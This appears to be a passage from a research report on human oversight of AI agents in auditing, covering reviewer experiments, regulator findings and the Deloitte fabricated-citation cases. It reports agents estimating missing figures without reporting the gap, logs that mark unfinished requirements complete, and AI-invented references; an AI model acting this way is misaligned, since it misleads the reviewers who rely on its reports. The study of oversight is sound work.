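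An audit reviewer has a harder task, because nobody supplies a list of correct matches. But the reviewer also has more at stake than a teacher in a survey who reads one exercise by an imaginary student. The experiment is good evidence that an AI label can change a professional's judgement, but its results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in an audit.

### Checking an agent's log

Reviewers usually see more than an agent's answer. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether people can find errors in a record of the agent's steps. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, browses the web and shows its actions as text and screenshots.

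In one study, participants supervised an agent while it calculated how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. The agents in FinancialAuditBench also tended to fill gaps that they should have reported.

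The researchers then tried three shorter displays. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the pump maker's audit, an agent could also follow a reasonable process (find the contract, compare the price, record the result) without opening a side letter.

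In the last study, the researchers compared the original display with a new one that combined the list of requirements with the full log. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each. Accuracy was 72.9% with the original display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48.

The detailed figures imply that the new display did not help people catch errors, since participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain came from correct answers, two of which participants had rejected with the original display. People who correctly identified an error did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

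One possible cause is that the display put a green tick beside every requirement that the agent's log recorded as complete, even if the agent had not completed it. An audit firm that lets agents tick off procedures in a workpaper should expect the same problem. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. If reviewers caught the same share of errors in workpapers from the best model in the main FinancialAuditBench comparison, about 14% of that model's workpapers would still be wrong after review.

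Rejecting correct work can also create a lot of extra work when errors are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payment matches and 30 are wrong. At the rates measured with the original display, a reviewer would catch 54% of the wrong matches, or 16, and reject about 8% of the correct ones, or about 81. These rates come from a handful of answers, so the calculation only illustrates why a firm needs to measure both kinds of mistake.

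### Reviewers who had an AI assistant

Reviewers may do better if they can question a second AI about what the first one did. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out scientific research and keeps a structured record of every step. An "audit agent" can search this record, trace a claim to its source and rerun an analysis.

The researchers took a paper about one of the system's projects and inserted errors that misrepresented the results. Eight people then had an hour to find errors. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the research records and an audit agent.

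People with the audit agent found an average of 3.50 inserted errors, compared with 0.25 for those without it. In total, 14 of the 33 findings they reported matched an inserted error, compared with 1 of 21 for those without the agent. The unmatched findings could be false alarms or real errors that the researchers had not inserted.

The difference is large, but each group had only four people, so a single skilled or careless reviewer could change it substantially. The group with the audit agent also had records that the other group lacked, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the records. A different test by Queen and colleagues suggests that the records matter. They falsified 25 of 50 claims and asked an AI auditor to find the false ones without human help. Its score, which combines errors found with false alarms avoided, was 0.97 out of 1 when it had the records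 and 0.27 when it had only the report.

One of the human reviewers usefully challenged an error that the audit agent had reported, and got the agent to withdraw the claim by pointing to a figure in the paper. But Queen and colleagues did not test the agent alone on the paper that the eight people read, so their results don't show whether the people improved on the agent's findings overall.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) does include that comparison, for a task that resembles a policy audit. A default judgment is a court ruling for one side because the other side did not respond. Reviewers checked whether court filings met a set of legal requirements. Without help, they did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. With its help, they matched the assistant alone on most requirements and sometimes did better. They caught most of its wrong recommendations,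 and the losses from accepting the rest were smaller than the gains from accepting good advice.

People may be less able to correct an AI on the cases where it most needs their help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. It produced no clear gain when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw the model's output adopted its incorrect answers more often than not.

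When an agent escalates a hard question, including its proposed answer helps the reviewer work faster but may also lead them to the wrong answer. For an important item, the firm could hide the proposal until the reviewer has answered, as Arslan suggested for AI checkers.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found the opposite mistake in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists made some diagnoses with an AI system's estimate of the probability of each abnormality and others without it. The researchers judged the diagnoses against the combined opinion of five specialists.

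The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so the radiologists' judgments contained information that the AI's estimates lacked. In practice, seeing the AI's estimates did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average.

The radiologists did take the AI's estimates into account, and the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. AI assistance helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, or when the radiologist was unsure. It hurt when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologist was already confident that the patient did not have the condition. The benefits and harms roughly cancelled out.

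Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes best explained the results. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the two estimates as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The first mistake alone would make AI less useful but could not make diagnoses worse, so the harm came from the second, which led radiologists to count the same evidence twice.

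An auditor can make the same error with a contract. Suppose that, before reading an ambiguous clause, a reviewer thinks it is as likely as not to grant a discount, and after reading it puts the probability at 70%. An agent reads the clause and also estimates 70%. If the two estimates came from independent evidence, together they would justify a probability of about 84%. But if both depend on the same ambiguous wording, the probability should stay close to 70%. The reviewer should look for other evidence, such as the customer's payments.

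The AI in this experiment was an image classifier that gave probabilities without written reasons, so people might respond differently to an agent that explains its conclusions. The experiment is still strong evidence that adding a skilled person to an accurate AI does not automatically improve the result. The researchers calculated that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate.

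### Auditors who discount AI-supported advice

Experiments have also found that auditors can rely too little on AI. Holmstrom and Peters, in a proposal for a new study, cite earlier research in which auditors gave less weight to evidence against a client's position when it came from an AI system than when the same evidence came from a human specialist.

*Coping with Changing Skill Requirements* (2025) looked for a cause in an experiment with highly experienced auditors from firms in the Netherlands. The auditors assessed a client's discount rate, which converts future income into its value today. If the rate is too low, an asset looks more valuable than it is. In every version of the case, management's rate was aggressively low and a valuation specialist pointed this out. The only difference was that some auditors read that the specialist's advice relied heavily on AI, while others read that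 it relied on AI less.

Before the case, some auditors wrote about their weakest professional skill, which was often a digital one. These auditors discounted a specialist's advice more when it relied heavily on AI, and considered the specialist less competent, even though the conclusion and the specialist's qualifications were the same. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not react this way.

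Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, argue that experienced auditors who feel their skills are losing value may protect themselves by dismissing AI. This distrust of AI made auditors less sceptical of the client. Those who discounted the specialist's advice were more willing to accept management's aggressive figure.

Auditors may also undervalue work that seems to have taken little effort. Researchers interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy found that reviewers judged audit work done with data analysis partly by how much effort it seemed to have taken. Reviewers could therefore rate a receivables workpaper that an agent finished in 12 minutes lower than one with the same figures that took a junior auditor eight hours.

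### Red flags and reports that reviewers did not create

In an experiment summarised by NC State (2025), a data analysis test revealed a warning sign of fraud. Auditors who had inherited the test from someone else were less likely to follow up sceptically than those who had helped develop it. The researchers attribute this to a weaker sense of ownership.

The test in that experiment worked, but the auditor's response to it suffered, and a benchmark of the software would not measure that response. The finding matters for AI agents because a firm's central team usually builds them. An earlier version of the paper, *Inheriting vs. Developing Audit Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, mentions tests that auditors inherit from such teams. If a central team's agent flags an unusual sale by the pump maker, the auditor who receives the flag may not pursue it as hard as one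 who had helped design the test.

Reviewers may also adopt an AI's conclusions with little change. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to audit an AI shopping assistant by trying to make it fail, for instance by getting it to recommend something unsafe. Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI agents. One suggested questions to ask, another looked for failures in the conversation, and the third drafted a report.

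The help made students better at finding failures. Their average success rate per attempt rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of approaches. But their judgements closely followed the AI's. The agent that looked for failures flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, and in 264 of those the student recorded the same type of failure. Students submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unedited. One student said that with AI help they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

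Agreement alone does not prove over-reliance, since the students might have reached the same view themselves. But Park and colleagues counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successful, so at least 224 of the flagged exchanges were not successes by that measure. Several students complained that the agent reported too many problems. The students had 12 minutes and no professional duty, so they probably checked less than auditors would. The result is more a reason for caution about giving reviewers finished text to approve than an estimate of how often auditors would approve it unread.

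Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, predict that auditors who hand a procedure to AI will feel less motivated and then judge less well on later work. The document is a registered report proposal, written before data collection, so it has no findings. They propose to have some auditors complete a task on loan losses and others prompt an AI to complete it. One experiment would measure junior auditors' motivation, and another would test more senior auditors' judgement on a separate task. If the predictions are right, a firm that measured only the quality of the automated task would miss the decline in auditors' later judgement.

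### Results from 420 papers

These experiments differ so much that no single one can settle whether people and AI usually work well together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Its software uses AI agents to find papers, extract the results and update the analysis.

People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone (a standard deviation measures how widely results vary). If performance follows a bell curve, the typical person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that also allowed a comparison with AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. A 2024 analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

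An audit firm could therefore see its auditors improve with an agent's help and still catch fewer errors than the agent would alone. Suppose auditors find 60% of incorrect invoices, an agent finds 85%, and auditors who use the agent find 75%. The firm would see a gain of 15 percentage points, but its auditors would be missing errors that the agent had caught. To notice this, the firm would have to test the agent alone.

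The averages should not be applied directly to auditing. Results varied widely between experiments, and the experiments that tested AI alone may differ from the rest. The averages also combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, while an audit firm may care far more about one missed fraud than about many small delays. AI agents did most of the analysis, and the researchers call their own review of 30 papers at each stage a sanity check.

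Across the experiments, people gained more from AI when it was better than they were at the task and when it gave explanations. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign these conditions at random, so other differences between the experiments might explain the patterns. People in the Microsoft studies accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable, which is a reason to be especially careful about explanations.

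### Why both mistakes appear

An AI label made Greek teachers more willing to accept a harsh grade but made Dutch auditors less willing to accept good advice. The label's effect on trust depends on what the AI's output means to the reviewer.

If auditors behaved like the teachers, they would be especially likely to accept an agent's unjustified criticism of a client. The Dutch auditors seem to contradict that, because they discounted the specialist's advice even though it was critical of management. One difference is that the teachers were checking a single grade, while the auditors had just written about a professional weakness. Experiments with auditors would need to include both false alarms and false reassurance to show which auditors accept more often.

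Expertise has mixed effects because people can be confident in different things. The AI label had a clear effect on the teachers who were confident with technology, held postgraduate degrees or were under 51, although the differences between some groups were uncertain. Confidence in one's own judgement can have the opposite effect. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI scientists, cites evidence that people who overestimate their own skill rely too little on AI. So a firm cannot assume that its most senior auditors or keenest AI users will be its best reviewers.

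*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. An auditor who made both mistakes would read a contract less carefully because the agent was confident, and then trust that hurried reading over the agent's answer.

Workload probably makes over-reliance worse, but these experiments provide less direct evidence of this effect. Participants in the Microsoft studies found the logs overwhelming, and some said they would check less carefully in everyday life. Participants had about five minutes for each answer, while the reviewer of the pump maker's payment matches had 24 seconds for each, so the 54% detection rate could be too high an estimate for that job.

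Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer should reduce over-reliance, because the reviewer has something to compare the answer with. Some of the students who audited the shopping assistant said that seeing the AI's suggestions first had narrowed their own ideas. But in one version of the experiment with radiologists, they always assessed a patient without AI before they saw its estimate, and there was no evidence that the order affected the quality of their diagnoses. A reviewer who has already reached a conclusion may defend it, and so rely on the AI too little instead of too much.

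### Remedies that researchers have tested

A good remedy should help reviewers reject wrong output without making them reject more correct output. Several of the tested remedies only raise or lower trust in general. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes an exercise in which people debugged an AI system to learn its weaknesses. They came to rely on the system less overall but got no better at telling good advice from bad. Warning auditors that agents make mistakes could have the same effect.

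*Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) describes a second experiment, in which auditors who wrote about their strongest skills gave a specialist's AI-supported advice more weight than auditors who wrote about their commute to work. This was an improvement because the advice was good. But it was good in every version of the experiments, so they cannot show whether confident auditors would also accept bad advice more readily. A firm should test that before it uses the writing exercise to prepare people to review the work of AI agents, which are often wrong.

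A memo is a more promising remedy for auditors who inherit a test. In the experiment on warning signs of fraud, these auditors lost less scepticism when they read a brief memo on how others had developed the test. A firm could attach a similar note to each agent, explaining why the central team built it, which documents it reads and which errors it made in testing. The firm would need to check that the note still works, because the original experiment used conventional data analysis and an agent's behaviour is harder to describe in a short memo.

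Training has had modest results. In the trial with 522 peer reviewers, short training packages improved error detection only slightly. Across randomised trials, measures aimed at reviewers improved review quality by 0.20 standard deviations. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had seen 50 examples of the AI's output and passed a comprehension test, but still combined its estimates badly with their own. The team behind the Greek experiment is developing a course that shows teachers how their judgement is likely to go wrong, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. This more specific training might work better, but the team has not yet reported a test of it.

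Changing what reviewers can see has produced both the best and the most disappointing results. The improved display in the Microsoft studies saved people time, but they accepted just as many wrong answers. The audit agent in DiscoveryAgent helped people find many more errors. One difference is that the display organised what the first agent had recorded about its own work, while the audit agent could test a claim by rerunning the analysis. For the pump maker's receivables, a tidier list of the agent's matches would probably help less than a tool that opens the bank statement and searches for each payment again. That tool would still need its own test, because reviewers can also rely too heavily on a second agent.

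Dividing the work between people and AI avoids some of these problems. An agent could match payments that appear clearly on bank statements, while auditors read ambiguous contracts without first seeing an agent's answer. The radiology experiment and the pattern across the 420 papers both favour this division over having a person review all of the AI's work, though neither involved auditors. The firm would still have to check a random sample of the agent's work.

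## Evidence from audit firms, surveys and failed reports

Most of the detailed evidence about accountants who use generative AI at work comes from bookkeeping. Audit files are confidential, and the firms that hold them decide what to publish. Evidence about AI in real audits comes mainly from surveys and regulators' inspections. The best-documented failures are in the large firms' non-audit reports.

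### Accountants who use AI bookkeeping software

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT worked with a company that makes AI accounting software. They analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms and surveyed 277 accountants, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. The surveys took place in November 2024 and March 2025. The blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) reports that almost all the respondents used the partner company's software, so the surveys probably included few people who had tried such software and given it up.

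Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who did not. Those who used AI extensively spent about 3.5 fewer hours on data entry in a 40-hour week. AI users finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. On average, accounts were finished about 22 days after the end of the month.

These comparisons are between people who chose AI and people who did not. An accountant with 30 clients has more reason to buy the software than one with ten, so a long client list could be a cause of AI use rather than a result. Choi and Xie acknowledge this problem in their trial registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), and planned an experiment to address it. Of about 300 accountants, 50 would work with AI, 50 would work without it and 200 would answer a survey. In a pilot, accountants randomly assigned to use AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately.

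The evidence on quality from the 79 firms is weaker. AI users divided transactions among 12% more accounts, for example by recording bonuses and benefits separately instead of putting both under payroll. This makes the books more informative if the categories are right. But software that wrongly filed a client dinner under "staff meals" would also make the ledger more detailed. Finishing the accounts sooner doesn't show that they are accurate either.

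### When accountants overrode the software

The software gives each suggestion a confidence score. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reported that senior accountants tended to step in when the score was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept a suggestion even if the software had marked it as uncertain. CFO Dive quoted the researchers as writing in the study that less experienced accountants may also underuse the AI's suggestions.

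Experience did not fully solve the problem. MIT Sloan reported that accountants in general still tended to follow the AI when it suggested several different categories for an uncertain transaction. Experienced accountants used AI somewhat more than others to categorise transactions and somewhat less for accruals, which are costs a company has incurred but not yet paid. This division of work is similar to the one the radiology experiment supported.

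The first person to review an audit workpaper is often fairly junior. If auditors behave like these accountants, a firm should send items that an agent marks as doubtful straight to a manager. It should also check the manager's changes, since an accountant who overrides the software can replace a correct category with a wrong one.

Murray noted in June 2025 that accountants were using AI tools mainly for bookkeeping and that AI had barely affected auditing. Audit firms have since released many more agents, but a study of bookkeepers cannot show how well auditors supervise those agents.

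### A case study by the company that sells the system

*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system called AIOS. All six authors work for Zafin, the financial software company that makes it. AIOS logs every step an agent takes. It has control points when a request arrives, when the agent has made a plan and when the result is ready. If an agent finds an instruction ambiguous, it can ask a question, and the work stops until a person answers.

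Zafin tested AIOS on 49 requests for new features in two of its own products. The requests were for software development, not audits or regulatory reports, although according to the abstract AIOS reduced "reporting work" on one of the products. Developers estimated that AIOS saved 38% of the effort on one product and 76% on the other, or 53% overall. Nobody completed the same requests without AIOS, so these figures depend on the developers' estimates of how long the work would otherwise have taken. Their team leaders checked the estimates.

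People had to steer or clarify the work an average of 2.9 times per request. Daya and colleagues did not measure the quality of the finished software, so it is unclear whether this was enough. They report that all the governance controls stayed in place, but not how often the people at the control points caught problems.

For audit firms, the case study is reasonable evidence that a company can log agents' work and pause it for human review while still saving some time. But Daya and colleagues call their results descriptive and say they do not establish cause and effect.

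### Surveys of auditors and executives

Jette Fabian and Nicole Ratzinger-Sakel of the University of Hamburg surveyed experienced auditors at one German Big Four firm about a tool for auditing management reports, in which directors describe the company's business and prospects. According to the University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* (2026), the tool links passages in the report to the legal disclosure requirements they may satisfy, and the auditor then reviews the links, much as in a policy audit.

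Auditors in the study had mostly positive views of the tool's effect on quality and efficiency, especially on standardised tasks. They found the tool less helpful for judging nuances of language, statements about strategy and areas where managers have discretion. Some worried that auditors would rely on it too much or lose skills. Opinions varied with rank, experience and involvement in the firm's digital projects.

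The university's summary does not give the number of respondents. Even a large survey would have a more basic problem, because an auditor who overlooks a missing disclosure does not know that the tool has failed. Auditors can probably judge whether a tool saves them time, but are less able to judge how many errors it has led them to miss.

Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports on a 2026 survey by Workiva, which sells financial reporting software. In the survey, 84% of executives in finance, audit and sustainability were somewhat or very confident in the accuracy of AI output in an annual report, even without human review. But 26% said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached the board or an external audience. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 10% were confident in unreviewed AI output despite knowing of such an error at their own organisation.

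The 26% is the share of executives who reported any errors, so it does not measure how often errors occur. An executive whose company found one wrong figure in 200 reports would give the same answer as one whose company found errors in half of them. The question also does not distinguish a slip in a board paper from a false statement to investors. A company can only detect errors if its internal auditors look for them, so some of the executives who reported none may work for the companies that check least. Accounting Today does not report the exact wording of the question or the number of respondents, both of which could affect the result.

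Workiva also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells specialised software. Its chief accounting officer told Accounting Today that generic AI tools cannot trace figures back to their source. The same article describes similar results from other companies. In a survey by the accounting firm Schellman, 74% of people who work in AI governance believed their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit, but 65% said it had had an AI-related incident or near miss in the previous two years. These surveys are fair evidence that executives' confidence is not a reliable substitute for testing.

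### What inspectors have found

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms certified their automated tools. The firms counted how many teams used the more popular tools, but mainly to manage software licences. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality.

The FRC also found that only two of the six firms recorded a tool's limitations in their certification templates, although others said they covered these in training or guidance. At some firms, older tools had never been through the formal certification process. Most firms recertified a tool only after a change, and they generally relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice when recertification was due. One firm set a maximum of three years between certifications, which is a sensible limit for conventional software but very long for an agent built on a language model.

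The findings are already old, because the firms supplied their information in 2024, when they used generative AI only in assistants such as chatbots and not to obtain audit evidence. They told the FRC that they planned to add checks for AI to their certification processes. The PCAOB interviewed US firms in the same year, and its findings, like the FRC's, are based on what firms said about their use of AI, not on tests of the tools.

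The FRC published guidance on AI agents in March 2026 and described it as the first from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). According to *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* (Barbour, 2026), the guidance was not a response to deficiencies identified in audits. This is mildly reassuring, but it would be more so if the firms had been measuring the effect of their tools, because an inspector who examines a sample of audits could easily miss a fault that appears in a few workpapers at each client.

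The FRC's ordinary inspections cover whole audits. In the year to 2026 it inspected 116 and judged that 79% were good or needed only limited improvements, the same share as the year before, according to its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026). Three needed significant improvements, down from ten. The grades do not separate audits that used AI from those that did not, so they cannot show whether AI tools affected audit quality.

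Ineffective supervision and review was a common cause of poor audits. Senior staff and specialists often became involved too late to challenge the work, and some senior staff were too involved in the detail to assess the work as a whole. The second problem is a reason for caution about having senior people recheck more of an agent's output. A partner who spends the afternoon rechecking the pump maker's sixty contracts may have less time to ask why revenue rose in a year when the whole industry was shrinking.

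Investigations of failed audits may eventually provide better evidence. In *AI*, an article for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, Jones and Highley (2026) expect the FRC to ask firms under investigation why they chose a tool, how they tested it, how much the team used it and how people reviewed its output. They also describe a growing gap between the six largest firms and the rest of the market, where many firms are waiting to invest. So evidence about smaller firms will probably take longer to appear.

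### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The best-documented failure is Deloitte's report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which had commissioned an independent assurance review of the IT system behind its automated penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with legislation and the department's policies, so the work was similar to a policy audit.

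DEWR had agreed to let Deloitte use a language model to analyse the code. The known errors came from two smaller jobs at the end of the project. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte said its staff had used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, they gave the AI their list of sources, the draft citations and a style guide.

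The July 2025 report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five pages. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. In an enquiry released by DEWR (2025), a journalist wrote that the report used this article, which is about welfare conditions, to support a point about software architecture. A reviewer could discover that the books were invented by searching a library catalogue, but would have to read Carney's article to see that it did not support the point. Fortune (2025) reported that the corrected report also removed an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment.

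Deloitte had trained its staff to review all AI output against the sources. That check should have caught the errors, and Deloitte has given two accounts of what happened. On 2 September it told the Department of Finance that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but not all. On 14 October its Australian chief executive sent DEWR a letter of apology, which said that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts can be true if the review was too superficial to count as appropriate.

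A much simpler check might also have worked. The staff had given the AI a list of sources, so ordinary software could have compared the finished citations with that list and flagged every changed or added title. The check would have failed only where the original list was wrong.

An outsider, Chris Rudge, found the problem and alerted journalists. Rudge researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney. The Australian Financial Review contacted Deloitte on 22 August, seven weeks after the report's date. Rudge found up to 20 errors, according to Newsday (2025). A specialist had an advantage over a general reviewer, because a specialist would be suspicious of an unfamiliar book attributed to a well-known colleague.

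DEWR asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587. Officials told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded this amount from its A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The government therefore paid 78% of the contract price, plus the cost of dealing with the errors.

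Deloitte and DEWR also disagreed about what Deloitte had disclosed. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR of the cause of the errors. DEWR replied that Deloitte's staff had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never mentioned AI. It added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. A client that does not know where a firm has used AI cannot decide which parts of a report to check more carefully.

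Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a full review of the report. The firm sent DEWR a corrected version on 26 September and stood by all its findings and recommendations. The new version disclosed that AI had helped to analyse the code, but Deloitte's covering letter did not list any new disclosure about the citations, where the problems had started. DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). Deloitte's review had apparently not caught every error, even though the reviewers knew that the report contained some.

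### Other reports with invented sources

*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, November 2025) describes a similar problem in Canada. Deloitte had written a report for a provincial government on the province's shortage of nurses and doctors. The report cited several studies that did not exist and attributed them to real researchers. Looking up each study or emailing the named researchers before publication would have revealed this.

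KPMG had to withdraw a report on the use of AI agents in business that it had published in October 2025. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked the report's 45 citations and found fabricated and garbled ones, according to Sherman (2026) in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*. GPTZero gains publicity from such discoveries, but anyone can check whether a cited source exists. News of the errors appeared in June 2026, about eight months after publication. KPMG had published the report under its own name, so the most obvious damage was to its reputation.

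In August 2026, TechRadar reported fabricated citations and false footnotes in several PwC reports from 2024 to 2026 (*PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*). Governments have had similar problems. Bhattacharya (2026) collected five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or semi-official documents (*Fake citations, nonexistent studies*).

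None of these reports was an audit opinion. Auditing standards, which require workpapers and a second review, do not apply to a firm's articles about business trends, so the firms may well have checked those articles less carefully than they would an audit. The cases are still relevant because the same firms are giving AI agents to their auditors, and Deloitte's Australian staff had received the kind of AI training that audit firms count as a safeguard.

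### Errors that outsiders cannot find

Invented references dominate the public cases partly because they are easy to find. The reports and library catalogues are public, so a sceptical reader can prove an error in minutes. If an agent missed a discount in one of the pump maker's contracts, no academic or journalist could discover it, because the contract and the workpaper are confidential. The error might come to light only if the company got into difficulty or an inspector happened to choose that audit. Agents may therefore make far more or far fewer errors of this kind than the public cases suggest.

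No one can calculate an error rate from the failures that became public, either. Suppose that firms have published 10,000 reports with help from AI and outsiders have exposed ten bad ones. Those ten would be 10% of the reports outsiders checked if they carefully checked 100, but only 0.2% if they checked 5,000. Outsiders also choose reports that already look suspicious, so the share of bad reports among those they check could be well above the share among all reports.

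There is no good baseline for how often people make errors without AI either. Human authors also misquote sources and copy references they have not read, although they rarely cite a nonexistent book by accident. To find out whether AI has made reports less reliable, someone would have to check random samples of reports written with and without it, including those nobody has complained about.

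## What a blinded human study would need to show

Checking random samples of published reports would show how often they are wrong, but not whether AI caused the errors, because firms choose which jobs to give to AI. If a firm used agents only for its simplest clients, its AI-assisted audits could look better than the rest even if the agents made more mistakes on equally hard work. An experiment can avoid this by assigning the work at random, and blinding keeps people's opinions of AI from affecting the results.

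### Three claims that need separate tests

A firm that calls its audit agents reliable could be making any of these claims:

- Audits that agents produce are as good as audits that people produce.
- People who use AI find as many errors as people who work without it.
- Reviewers notice when the evidence an agent cites does not support its finding.

A firm could prove one of these and still be wrong about the others. Suppose agents find 85% of the pump maker's missing discounts and junior auditors find 80%. Managers then correct half of what the juniors missed but only a tenth of what the agents missed, because the agents' workpapers look more convincing. The finished audits would miss 10% of the discounts with juniors and 13.5% with agents.

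The table gives a design for each claim and lists what each group of people should not know.

| Claim | Comparison | Hidden from graders | Hidden from reviewers | Hidden from analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' audits are as good as people's | Agents and audit teams work on copies of the same files | Who produced each workpaper | Which items hold seeded errors | Which arm used agents |
| People with AI find as many errors | Auditors work with or without an agent, at random | Which auditors had the agent | Which items hold seeded errors, and how many there are | Which arm had the agent |
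| Reviewers notice unsupported citations | Reviewers judge findings with the right evidence and with evidence from another case | Which findings have the wrong evidence | Which findings have the wrong evidence | Which group of findings has the wrong evidence |

A seeded error is a mistake that researchers plant in the material so that they can count how many people find it. Analysts need blinding because they also make choices, such as whether to exclude a reviewer who approved everything in ten minutes. They can choose more fairly if the data file calls the two arms X and Y.

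### Comparing finished audits

To test whether agents' audits are as good as people's, researchers could take the files of completed audits, remove the auditors' work and plant errors. An audit team and a system of agents would each audit a copy. Experienced auditors from other firms would then grade the workpapers and record which planted errors the team and the agents each reported.

Both arms should get the same amount of human review. The study would be biased against the agents if it compared their raw output with workpapers that a manager had already corrected, and in their favor if it compared their reviewed output with a junior's first draft.

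The closest existing study is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including accountants, auditors and compliance officers. The researchers work at OpenAI, which makes some of the models they tested. Professionals based the tasks on their own work. For a public subset of 220 tasks, people from the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one from a professional and the others from AI models.

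In September 2025, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. A later conference poster for *GDPval* reported roughly 74% for the top model. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Without ties, two equally good professionals would each win half the time, so the newest of these scores are well above parity. The news site EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later model, GPT-6 Astra.

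### How much GDPval shows about audits

The overall scores are a poor guide to audit work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that results by occupation ranged from consistently low to near parity. The public subset has only five tasks for accountants and auditors and five for compliance officers. Five tasks are too few to show where auditing falls in that range. If a model did well on four of the five, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

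Some of the five are not audits either. One, described in *GDPVAL* (amaarora, 2025), is an audit of anti-financial-crime risk, but another requires the profit and loss figures for a music tour. Averages can also hide weak areas. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tested models on professional knowledge from 116 occupations. GPT-5.4 answered 60.3% of the questions correctly overall but none of those for actuaries, although each occupation had only about four questions on average.

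A more basic problem is that GDPval measures which piece of work an expert prefers. Graders considered style and layout as well as accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance. A tidy workpaper that missed the pump maker's discount could therefore beat an untidy one that found it, and two workpapers that both missed it could tie.

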